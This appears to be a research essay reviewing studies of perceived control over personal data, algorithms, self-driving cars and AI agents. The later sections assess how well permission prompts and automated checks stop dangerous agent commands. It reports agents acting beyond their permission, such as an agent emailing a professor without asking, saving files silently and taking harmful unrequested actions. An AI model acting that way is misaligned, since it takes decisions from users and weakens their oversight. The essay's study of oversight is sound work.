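Most people put up with data collection every day, and a misleading sense of control is only one possible reason. They may think it a fair exchange for discounts and free services, or they may object to it but see no point in resisting. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, call this second attitude digital resignation. They consider it a rational response to surveillance and argue that companies' routine practices encourage people to feel helpless.

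People may behave the same way whether they accept surveillance, wrongly feel protected or have given up, so researchers have asked them what they think. For *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Turow, Hennessy and Draper surveyed 1,506 American internet users by telephone. They classed 58 per cent as resigned, meaning that these people wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online but had come to accept that they had little. In a 2022 survey of 2,014 people, funded by an unrestricted grant from Facebook, the figure was 74 per cent. Most people took the later survey online, so the change of method may explain some of the rise.

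Both surveys asked people whether they would let their usual supermarket record all their purchases in exchange for discounts. In 2015, 43 per cent said yes, as did 47 per cent in 2022. The researchers stressed that most of those who accepted were resigned (57 per cent in 2015 and 81 per cent in 2022), and concluded that people accept such deals more out of resignation than because they think them fair.

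That conclusion does not follow, because most of the people who refused were resigned too. The 2015 percentages imply that about 42 per cent of resigned people accepted the deal, compared with 44 per cent of everyone else. Turow and colleagues themselves reported that resignation had no statistical relationship with taking the discounts (a correlation of −0.01), while belief in the fairness of such trades had a strong one (0.56). The 2022 figures give the resignation theory more support, since they imply that 51 per cent of resigned people accepted, against 34 per cent of the rest. However, resigned people were also richer and better educated on average, which might account for some of the gap.

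The 2015 interviews cast doubt on the idea that people knowingly accept surveillance. The interviewers then described what the supermarket might infer from a customer's shopping. Acceptance fell from 43 to 33 per cent if the supermarket would infer whether the customer tended to buy low-fat food, to 21 per cent if it would infer the family's health, and to 19 per cent if it would infer the customer's race or ethnicity. More than half of those who accepted the original deal had therefore not agreed to everything their data could reveal.

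Evidence of false confidence is mixed. In 2022, 69 per cent of respondents trusted themselves to make the right decisions about their data, although 77 per cent got no more than nine of 17 factual questions right. But 80 per cent agreed that it would be naive to think they could reliably protect their data. Only 18 per cent said they did not care what companies learned about them.

People who want control over their data and believe they have little have not necessarily given up, since a campaigner for privacy laws might say the same. In the 2022 survey, 46 per cent agreed with a more direct statement of resignation, that trying to protect one's data makes no difference. Grant (2021), in *Data Capitalism and the User*, summarizes a German study in which internet users did not consider privacy protection entirely futile. Some resignation may also be a result of people's behaviour rather than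 its cause. Hoffmann and Lutz, in *Privacy Cynicism*, describe cynicism as a way of coping that lets worried people justify using a service anyway.

Researchers could get better evidence by changing what people know and seeing whether their behavior changes. For example, they could tell some supermarket customers how little their privacy settings protect them, and convince others that refusing the discount would stop the data collection.

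| Why a customer takes the deal | After learning that the settings do little | After learning that refusal would work |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks it is fair | still takes it | still takes it |
| She wrongly feels protected | more likely to refuse | still takes it |
| She thinks resistance is pointless | still takes it | more likely to refuse |

Real customers would fit the table less neatly, because a person can lose hope of controlling what data brokers know about her and still trust the settings on her phone too much.

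### Algorithms that people can adjust

A little control can also improve people's decisions by making them willing to use something better than their own judgement. People often abandon a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes, even when their own mistakes are bigger, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, looked for a way to reduce it.

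Researchers asked 288 people to predict how 20 real high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, and paid them up to $5 for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model, but learned that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to choose between the model's predictions, unchanged, and their own. Others could choose the model and adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and still others could choose it and overrule 10 of its 20 predictions.

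People who could change the model's predictions were considerably more likely to choose the model, which made their predictions more accurate. In a second experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues varied how far people could move the predictions, and this made little difference. People seemed to want some control, without minding much how little they had. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the model were also more likely to believe it was superior.

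This was a good outcome because the model deserved more trust than people gave it. The experiments did not test a model that deserved less trust, but the adjustments would not have warned people against using one. If a tiny adjustment reassures people as much as a large one, their willingness to use a system is weak evidence of how much control they have over it.

### Safety demands for self-driving cars

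A passenger in a self-driving car gives up control, and people often say that it would have to be far safer than a human driver. In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked 1,745 Americans to imagine booking a car through a service such as Uber. Some said how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Others answered the same question about a human driver with a known safety record.

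Only 11 per cent of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver. Researchers at the RAND Corporation had estimated that introducing the cars at that level of safety, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. But the figure is poor evidence of a special fear of automation, because even fewer people would accept a human driver who was only 10 per cent safer than average. People get into taxis every day without asking about the driver's record, so they probably set a stricter standard in a survey than they do in practice.

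A difference between software and people did appear at higher levels of safety. In a third study, with 1,925 participants, people on average required a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68 per cent.

Shariff and colleagues attributed the high demands partly to overconfidence. The typical respondent in the first study thought that 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as she did. This could be true even for most drivers. If nine drivers have one accident each and a tenth has eleven, the average is two, so nine of the ten are twice as safe as average. The second study avoided this problem by asking people where they ranked among American drivers. The typical respondent claimed to be safer than 76 per cent of them, which is too high, since the typical driver is safer than only half.

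But overconfidence does not seem to explain why people want extra safety from software. In the third study, the researchers told half of the participants that most people overrate their own abilities. These participants lowered their own average rank from 73 to 61 and became less demanding of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change detectably.

Loss of control does not explain the difference either, at least in these studies, because the respondent was a passenger in both cases. To test the effect of control, researchers would need to compare two self-driving cars with the same safety record, where only one lets the passenger take the wheel. The third study also dates from May 2018, before driverless taxis had opened to the general public, so most respondents were judging something they had never tried.

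### Trading control for better results

Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, compared the effect of control with that of the quality of the result. In their first experiment, 211 people in the UK imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and chose between a human expert and an algorithm. Each adviser had an expected profit of either 3 or 21 per cent, and either made a recommendation that the participant could reject or took the money from the participant's account and invested it without asking. Participants marked their choice on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

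Profit affected the average score far more than control did. The score rose from 2.57 to 4.97 when the algorithm offered the higher profit, and from 3.49 to 3.99 when the participant had the final decision. In a second experiment, 210 people had a real £1 to invest, and control made no detectable difference.

Control mattered much more in the third experiment, in which 210 people imagined using a dating service. A human or an algorithm picked a match with 75 or 95 per cent accuracy, and participants either had the final say or did not. Giving participants the final say over the algorithm's choice raised the algorithm's score from 2.66 to 4.36, while greater accuracy raised it from 2.89 to 4.19.

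Schaap and colleagues concluded that the value of control depends on the kind of decision. That is plausible, but the experiments also offered different rewards for giving up control. The better investment adviser promised seven times the profit of the worse one, while the better matchmaker was right only about a quarter more often. A smaller difference in profit might have made control look more important in investing too. Where participants had real money at stake, it was only £1, and they might have cared more about having the final say over their savings.

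### Control as something people value

The dating result suggests that wanting control need not be an error. Many people want to choose their own partners, and would want to even if they knew an algorithm would choose better. Psychologists such as Edward Deci and Richard Ryan regard autonomy as a basic human need, so a person who gives up some accuracy to keep it may be getting something she wants. The experiment doesn't show that this was the participants' reason, since some may have expected to choose better than a matchmaker who was wrong a quarter of the time.

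The same reply applies to the students who published more when a tick box asked their permission. Some may have objected less to publication than to someone else deciding on it, and asking them would have removed that objection. Brandimarte and colleagues accepted that control over personal information may be ethically necessary for privacy, even though control is not enough to protect it.

This defence works only when the control is real. A woman who wants the final say over whom she meets doesn't get it from a "reject" button that the dating service ignores, even if the button makes her feel better. The students' boxes did determine what appeared in the bulletin, but not what readers would do with it. If researchers reminded students of this before they ticked the boxes, and the students still published just as much, it would be harder to call their choice complacent.

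## Which features of AI agents alarm or reassure people

Most people have to imagine an AI agent when a pollster asks about one. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 51 per cent of American adults said they did not use chatbots, and 24 per cent said they used one every day. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked an open-ended question about AI, almost nobody mentioned agents.

Figures on the use of agents are scarce. AI Magazine (2026) reports that 16 per cent of people in a worldwide survey by the consultancy EY had used AI that acts without human intervention, and that nearly one in ten had let an agent buy something for them. These figures are only a rough guide, because EY advises companies on adopting AI and its description of such AI could also fit a spam filter.

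Polls can show how much people like the idea of an agent, but rarely which of its features they are reacting to. For example, an agent that pays bills handles money, needs personal data and does things that are hard to reverse, and people could be reacting to any of these. Few researchers have varied one feature of an agent while keeping the others the same, so much of the evidence comes from correlations or comparisons with older technologies.

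### What people tell pollsters

*When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, found that about eight in ten preferred AI systems that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, such as handling money or suggesting medical treatment, even if asking made the system slower. Among people who used AI every day at work, 94 per cent wanted a person to step in when it made a mistake. The project's summary does not include the exact questions, and people might answer differently after using an agent that interrupted them often.

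National polls show a similar pattern. In December 2025, YouGov found that 72 per cent of Britons would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval. In June 2026, it asked 1,126 American citizens which tasks they would let AI do without any human review or oversight. Sixty-five per cent said they definitely would not let it fly a plane they were on, and 57 per cent would not let it drive their family on the highway. The most acceptable tasks were negotiating the price of a major purchase and answering the respondent's calls and messages, but only 28 per cent would allow either one. Because the American question ruled out the oversight that most people say they want, the answers do not show how many would accept an agent that asked for approval first.

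People seem more open to riskier uses of AI agents when the agents ask before acting. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum where 503 people in the United States and India received balanced information, questioned experts and talked in small groups. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medicine and finance, but they were open to those uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed approval before completing an action. The Lab's summary gives no percentages, and the Lab ran the forum with companies that develop agents, including Meta and Microsoft.

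### Money

People are more comfortable with an agent that helps with their finances than with one that spends their money. In a Visa survey reported by Chain Store Age, 58 per cent of American consumers were comfortable with agents comparing prices, 38 per cent with agents completing a purchase, and 27 per cent with agents spending without limits. In Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard*, about a third of more than 4,000 American adults were comfortable with an agent moving money between their own accounts to avoid a fee, but only 15 per cent with one applying for credit in their name.

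The transfer and the credit application both involve money, but a customer can usually move the money back after a transfer, while an application brings in a lender and may create a debt. People may therefore be cautious about money partly because some financial commitments are hard to undo. The poll cannot confirm this, since people may also dislike debt or worry about their credit record.

Polls about letting AI shop disagree so widely that their wording must matter a good deal. YouGov found that 56 per cent of Americans would not let AI shop for them at all and another 24 per cent would insist on approving every transaction, leaving about 20 per cent who gave neither answer. But ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a poll in which 69 per cent would let AI buy something without approving the individual transaction. That figure could include people who would let an agent reorder washing powder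 and nothing else.

The higher figure comes from Croud, a marketing agency whose announcement gave no detailed survey dates or margin of error. Six in ten of Visa's respondents would not let an agent spend any amount without approval, even though Visa also has a commercial interest in agents that make payments. This makes YouGov's result more believable than Croud's.

### Trust in the agent and the kind of task

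In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of agents in nine areas of life. Each person read about one randomly chosen use in each area, which produced 2,601 sets of answers. The main question was how much of the task, from 0 (none) to 4 (all), the person would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

Average scores were highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). Personal finance was in the middle at 2.07, but answers were divided. Nineteen per cent were "none", the second-highest share of any area, and 17 per cent were "the entire amount", the third-highest. Some people are therefore open to using agents for finance, even though most people in the polls object to unsupervised spending.

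The researchers then tested which factors predicted a wish for more automation, holding the others constant. Trust in the agent was by far the strongest predictor. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.47 more points of desired automation. People who had already used AI for the same task wanted 0.16 points more, and each extra point of expected savings was associated with 0.07 points more. People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less. Concern about privacy had no detectable association with desired automation.

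All of this evidence is correlational, and two of the results are easy to misread. Trusting an agent to complete a task is close to wanting it to do the task, so a strong association between the two is unsurprising. The privacy result depends on comparing people who trust the agent equally. If an agent's request for bank records makes someone trust it less, and therefore want it to do less, this comparison would remove that effect, and privacy would appear not to matter.

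The participants had all used AI, and 62 per cent viewed it positively, so they were probably keener on agents than the public is. They also imagined the agents rather than using them.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some automation to describe in their own words how the AI should do the task. They emphasize that participants often wanted the agent to do much of the work while a human kept the final say. But only 9 per cent of the usable answers explicitly asked for human control, such as review or approval. When the Collective Intelligence Project offered people the choice, eight in ten preferred an agent that asks. The two surveys covered different people and tasks, but the gap suggests that many people want to be asked when a pollster raises the idea but do not think of it themselves.

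### Reversibility and the visibility of actions

In another study, *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used a real agent, OpenClaw, to complete five tasks. OpenClaw is open-source and can read files, run commands and send messages. The students rated it from 1 to 5 after each task.

| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
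|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | high | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students were most cautious about the email, even though the assignment had higher stakes because a mistake could mean handing in the wrong file. High stakes alone therefore don't explain what alarmed them. All 20 objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, including one who had told it to send the message but still expected it to pause first. The researchers call this reaction delegation regret, in which a user accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent had not acted without permission.

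Pochampally and colleagues concluded that what mattered was probably the combination of an irreversible action and an outside audience. The email could not be recalled, and a professor would supposedly read it. They also classed the assignment task as irreversible, but there the agent only checked the files, so the student could recheck them before submitting. Whether the agent or the student takes the last step may therefore explain the difference as well as reversibility does.

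Some of the trust may also have been lost simply because the agent did the email task less well. The students gave the email 3.70 for success, while every other task scored at least 4.30. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, and the 20 students, all from one university, were a small and unusually technical group. A better test would have the agent send the same email to everyone, but let half of the participants cancel it within a minute.

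The students also disliked actions they could not see. When the agent planned a schedule, it saved a file on the computer without mentioning it, and eight of the 20 students were surprised to find it. The schedule was useful and the file was easy to delete, so neither poor quality nor irreversibility explains the reaction well. When asked which safeguards they wanted, 15 of the 20 chose better previews of the agent's actions. These comments are suggestive, but the study had no comparison group using a version of OpenClaw that disclosed what it was doing.

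### Personal data and autonomy

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on agents' access to personal data, reported in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*. They asked 450 Americans for real information about themselves, including things they would not want colleagues or relatives to know. An agent then spoke for each participant in a text chat about work or a family trip, with software playing the other people.

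The researchers randomly varied whether the agent had all of the participant's information, only what the participant had not marked as private, or none. They also varied whether the agent asked permission to send every message, only messages in which a separate AI system detected something sensitive, or none.

The agent's access to personal data had a large effect. Compared with participants whose agent knew everything about them, those whose agent knew nothing scored 2.07 points lower on privacy concern, and those whose agent knew only what they were happy to share scored 1.39 points lower. Both groups also trusted the agent more and were more willing to use it. These results are a reason not to conclude from Wheeler and colleagues' survey that privacy is unimportant.

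However, participants whose agent had full access were reacting to more than the access itself. The researchers checked the records to make sure that each of them had come across at least one sensitive item in the agent's messages, so they had all seen the agent reveal a secret or try to. People whose agent reads their whole inbox but never repeats any of it might be much less concerned.

Fully autonomous agents, which never asked for approval, caused no significantly greater concern than agents that always asked. Participants were most at ease with an agent that asked only about sensitive messages. Participants with this agent reported 0.79 points less privacy concern, 0.49 points more trust and 0.48 points more perceived control than people who approved every message, although they had less actual say over what the agent sent. The researchers suggest that constant requests tire people and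 leave them with the work of catching every mistake.

The reassurance was only partly justified. The detector almost never raised a false alarm, but it missed about one in six messages that disclosed something sensitive. An agent that asked only when the detector flagged a message would have sent those without permission. However, 68 per cent of the people with this agent correctly identified leaks, compared with 62 per cent of those who approved everything. The difference is about nine people in a group of 150, which is weak evidence that they had become more alert but does not suggest that they had become careless.

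### Autonomy when more is at stake

The effect of autonomy may depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Rahman, Babiker and colleagues tested this in late 2023 with 316 people from the UK and 323 from Arab Gulf countries (*Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*). Participants read about cleaning robots and smart cars that needed either more or less human guidance, and whose errors had either manageable or serious consequences. They rated their concern about the risks from 1 to 6.

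| Consequences of an error | Automation | Concern, UK | Concern, Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manageable | low | 2.60 | 3.42 |
| Manageable | high | 2.63 | 3.35 |
| Serious | low | 4.44 | 4.06 |
| Serious | high | 5.16 | 4.26 |

British participants' concern was about two points higher when the consequences were more serious. More automation raised it by 0.72 points when the consequences were serious and hardly at all when they were not. The pattern was similar but weaker in the Gulf. Some people who seem not to mind a robot vacuum do mind a self-driving car.

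This is only an analogy for AI agents, because a car can kill people and most agents cannot do so directly. The less serious descriptions also seem to have involved the cleaning robot and the more serious ones the car, so the ratings may partly reflect how people feel about cars. Stakes may have mattered so much here and so little to the students using OpenClaw partly because a car can injure its passengers even with a human guiding it, whereas a mistaken file check does no harm until a student acts on it.

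### Benefits

In the same survey, people who expected an application to bring positive changes had fewer ethical concerns about it when errors could be serious. The survey's figures also indicate that perceived risk raised concern more among people who expected greater benefits, as the interaction between risk and benefit is positive in both samples. Rahman and colleagues concluded the opposite, that expected benefits weaken the link between perceived risk and ethical concern. The interaction is small, but it resembles what Gaskell and colleagues found for genetically modified food, where perceived risk mattered least to people who saw no point in the product.

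Studies of agents themselves provide only correlational and fairly modest evidence on benefits. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who expected greater savings tended to want more automation, but this association was much weaker than the one for trust. Participants would pay a median of only $5 a month for an agent, and in about 30 per cent of cases they would pay nothing. The question about savings covered only money. People who wanted a lot of automation could choose freeing up time as a reason, but the comparison of factors left this out, so it may understate how much benefits matter for an agent that books flights or answers letters.

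### Who chose the exposure

Starr claimed that people tolerate far more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. If so, they may object most to agents that other people use on them. Some of YouGov's results from June 2026 fit this. Among American workers, 61 per cent definitely would not let AI decide whether they or a coworker lost their job, but only 31 per cent said the same about letting it assign their daily tasks.

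Other answers in the same poll do not fit this pattern. People objected most strongly to an AI pilot, although passengers choose to board a plane. Deciding whether the respondent got a mortgage or loan was among the three most acceptable uses, even though a bank would impose this on its customers. The size of the possible loss and the quality of the human alternative probably influence these answers too. For example, a worker may trust her manager's judgement about layoffs more than a customer trusts a loan officer's.

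None of these studies surveyed people affected by someone else's agent. The professor's email went to a test account, and the colleagues and relatives in the chat experiment were software. Wheeler and colleagues asked respondents for their own opinion of how much each task affected people they cared about, and found no relationship between these ratings and how much respondents wanted to delegate. The only evidence about the affected people themselves is an analogy with older hazards, and Starr's figures are a weak basis for it.

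### Familiarity and human-like manner

People who use AI often are much more willing to delegate to it. In the June poll, 52 per cent of Americans who used AI at least daily would let it negotiate a major purchase without oversight, compared with 8 per cent of those who never used it. But people who already trust AI are more likely to use it every day, so the difference does not show that using AI creates trust.

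Changes over time are a better but still rough test of whether familiarity reassures people. According to Pew, the share of Americans who said they interacted with AI at least several times a day rose from 22 per cent in February 2024 to 36 per cent in February 2026. If familiarity were very reassuring, trust should have risen noticeably too. YouGov, which polled 1,287 American adults in December 2025, concluded that greater exposure had not led to greater trust. However, regular users may have come to trust AI more while news about it made everyone else more wary.

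The students still wanted the agent to ask before it sent an email, even though all 20 had used ChatGPT. Using a chatbot may teach people what AI can write but not prepare them for software that also sends it.

There is even less evidence on whether a human-like manner alarms or reassures people. Wheeler and colleagues left the agent out of the pictures that accompanied their questions so that its appearance would not affect the answers. The other studies did not vary the agent's manner either.

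The nearest evidence is about chatbots. In YouGov's June poll, 13 per cent of Americans said they had confided something to a chatbot that they had told nobody else, and 10 per cent said they had an ongoing friendship with one. A friendly manner could therefore encourage people to share personal information. It is less clear that friendliness would lead them to delegate decisions, since respondents to Wheeler and colleagues' survey wanted the least automation in mental health and emotional support, where warmth matters most.

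A warm manner could also give people false reassurance. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which training language models to be warmer made them less reliable and more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. An experiment could test whether manner alone reassures people by giving two groups the same agent, with the same permissions and error rate, but making it chatty for one and terse for the other.

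### A coding agent and a payment agent

The scales from the 1978 questionnaire can help show why people might react differently to two agents. Suppose one agent fixes faults in a copy of a company's software, which a programmer reviews before release. Another pays a household's bills directly from a bank account. The invented ratings below show how the programmer might rate the first agent and how the account holder might rate the second.

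| Scale | 7 means | Coding agent (invented) | Payment agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | involuntary | 2 | 2 |
| Immediacy | delayed | 5 | 2 |
| Known to those exposed | not known | 5 | 3 |
| Known to science | not known | 4 | 4 |
| Controllability | controllable | 6 | 3 |
| Newness | old | 2 | 2 |
| Catastrophic potential | kills many at once | 3 | 1 |
| Dread | gut-level dread | 2 | 5 |
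| Severity | certain to be fatal | 2 | 1 |

The payment agent scores higher for dread and lower for control because the account holder can easily picture an empty account and may not get the money back after a payment to the wrong person. The programmer can reject a bad change from the coding agent before anyone uses it. But a fault that he misses could stay hidden for months and then affect every customer at once, so the coding agent scores higher for delay and catastrophic potential. An account holder who compared the two might find the payment agent more frightening even if the coding agent could do more damage.

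Small changes in what the agents are allowed to do could reverse some of these ratings. If the bank held each payment for a day and let the account holder cancel it, her score for control might rise from 3 to 6. If the company let the coding agent release its changes without review, the programmer's score might fall from 6 to 2. A poll that asked only about "coding agents" and "payment agents" would miss this, because respondents would have to guess what each agent could do without approval.

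The ratings would also depend on who gives them. A customer of the software company did not choose the coding agent and probably does not know it exists, so she might rate it 6 for voluntariness and 1 for control.

Some of the old scales fit agents badly. Two concern deaths, which hardly distinguish one office agent from another. A questionnaire designed for agents would need to cover lost money, exposed secrets and reversibility.

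### Which view fits best

The view that trust, benefits and values decide acceptance predicts most of these results. People react differently to agents depending on the task and who backs them, rather than fearing all agents alike. They would delegate a travel booking more readily than emotional support, and trust in the agent was more closely associated with willingness to delegate than anything else Wheeler and colleagues measured. In Visa's survey, 36 per cent trusted AI systems backed by banks and 28 per cent trusted independent ones, although a bank's branding does not by itself make an agent more accurate. As with genetic engineering, though, trust may be a result of acceptance rather than its cause.

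Slovic and Fischhoff's view that people care about consent as well as harm explains the students' reaction to the email better than trust does. Their average trust in the agent was still slightly above the middle of the scale, yet nearly all of them wanted it to ask first. The message went to a test account and hurt nobody, but the students thought the decision to send it belonged to them.

The chat experiment gives some support to the worry about complacency, because people felt more in control with an agent that asked them less often and sometimes sent private information without asking. Whether people's fear exceeds the danger is harder to judge. None of these studies compared people's concern with an estimate of the actual risk, so refusing to board a plane with an unsupervised AI pilot, for example, may be sensible.

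People's stated views of agents may also differ from how they use them. Someone who tells a pollster that an agent must always ask permission may turn the requests off after a week, or approve them without reading them. The version of OpenClaw that the students used sent emails without showing them to the user first, but none of the students ruled out using it again. OpenClaw has still attracted more than 370,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the software site GitHub since its launch in late 2025.

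## Whether approving an agent's actions makes it safer

Most people say they want an AI agent to ask before it acts. Developers often provide this through permission prompts, which let the user approve or reject an action before the agent takes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, has a manual setting in which it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to the company's *Choose a permission mode*.

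Approval prompts are likely to raise perceived control because the agent waits for the user's decision each time. A tick box had a similar effect in the privacy experiments, where students revealed more once they could use it to grant or refuse permission.

Effective control is harder to achieve than perceived control. Suppose an agent clearing a manager's inbox is about to delete forty unread messages. An approval prompt saves them only if the software requires approval for deletions, the manager reads the request, she understands which messages it covers, she refuses, and the agent does not then remove them some other way. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the prompt would save the messages only about a third of the time.

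### How people answer prompts

Many people admit to approving agents' requests without reading them carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Some people who volunteer for a study of permissions probably care about them more than most users do, so these figures may overstate how carefully users read requests.

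Reading an approval prompt carefully does not help much if the prompt leaves out the action's effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a short script, for example, can look routine without showing what the script will do. The reports cannot show how often prompts prevented harm, because people seldom report a deletion they stopped.

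### Dangerous commands in a test

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

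Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the check disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands were stopped by both, by each alone and by neither.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
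| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

At these rates, people would let through 864 of every 1,000 dangerous commands, while the check would let through 110. Using both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, because testers refused just six of the 116 commands that the check missed.

The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation for the drop, but unless the command's timing was random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Fatigue also cannot be the whole problem, because most testers approved the command even early in a session.

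These figures don't measure how often an agent proposes something dangerous. If a programmer received 100 requests a day and one in 10,000 were dangerous, she would approve a dangerous command about once every 116 working days, while the automated check would let one through about once every 909. If one request in a million were dangerous, both intervals would be a hundred times as long. The check would still let through about an eighth as many dangerous commands as she would, but the difference would matter much less.

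The test setting could have affected the result in either direction. Testers had no project of their own to lose, which gave them less reason to read the commands, but people who know that someone is evaluating them may try harder than usual. The study also doesn't report the check's false-alarm rate, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome. It presented the experiment as a reason to make the automated check the default, and told customers that business users who had adopted it completed about 25 per cent more code changes. An outside vendor ran the sessions, and small choices in the analysis are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 14 to 89 per cent, but Anthropic chose which commands to test.

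### Prompts in ordinary use

Anthropic found that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts in everyday work. That figure alone is not evidence of carelessness, since a careful user would do the same if 97 per cent of the requests were harmless. Anthropic contrasted it with users' responses to an agent's plan for a whole task, which they reject 39 per cent of the time. People evidently do read and push back when they judge something they understand. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the higher rejection rate does not show that people are better at spotting danger in plans.

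Sixty-two per cent of users had at some time bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. A fair comparison would therefore set the automated check against prompts as people use them, including the ones they have switched off.

Anthropic also re-examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings. Someone about to change a live database, for example, may well have switched to manual approval because the work was dangerous.

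Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the automated check as an option, called asking the user about every file change and command "a safe default". On 14 August 2026 the automated check became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The tester study gives little reason to expect that they will catch many problems, unless they review those changes more carefully than the testers read their prompts.

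### Fewer prompts, in plain language

People judge an agent's requests better when they can understand them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the assistant's assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a lounge pass and reading private messages.

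One group decided whether to approve each action. For another, an automated reviewer allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. The last group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
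|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Automated review first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Participants reported high control under all three designs, with no reliable difference between them. But those who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, and the difference between them and the group that approved every action was statistically significant. Feeling in control was therefore a poor guide to how much protection a design gave. The experiment had no group without any control, so it cannot show how much prompts increase that feeling.

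The rules failed mainly because participants used them to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an action they hadn't requested, they approved it two-thirds of the time. In 24 of 56 cases, they approved an action that they had said, before the task, the assistant should never take.

Some of these approvals were reasonable. About nine in ten people who were asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which most travellers would probably welcome. But nearly half let it read private messages. No real messages or money were involved, so people may have been less cautious than they would be with their own.

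Yan's participants who were asked to approve every action still refused about 60 per cent of the unrequested ones, while the professional testers refused only 14 per cent of dangerous commands. The studies are too different for a strict comparison, but the gap makes sense. Yan's participants read only 18 descriptions, which were in plain language and gave the amount or the recipient. Seven of the 18 gave them something to object to, so they had more practice at refusing than a programmer who sees one bad request among hundreds.

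### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users more often let an agent run without approving its actions, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of how people use its agents, found that those with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with about 9 per cent among more experienced users.

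Anthropic interpreted this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The survey by Salerno and colleagues fits that account, since 69 per cent of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents and 52 per cent checked the result at the end. However, 40 per cent also let agents run with little monitoring. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said, "I'm not going to read anything."

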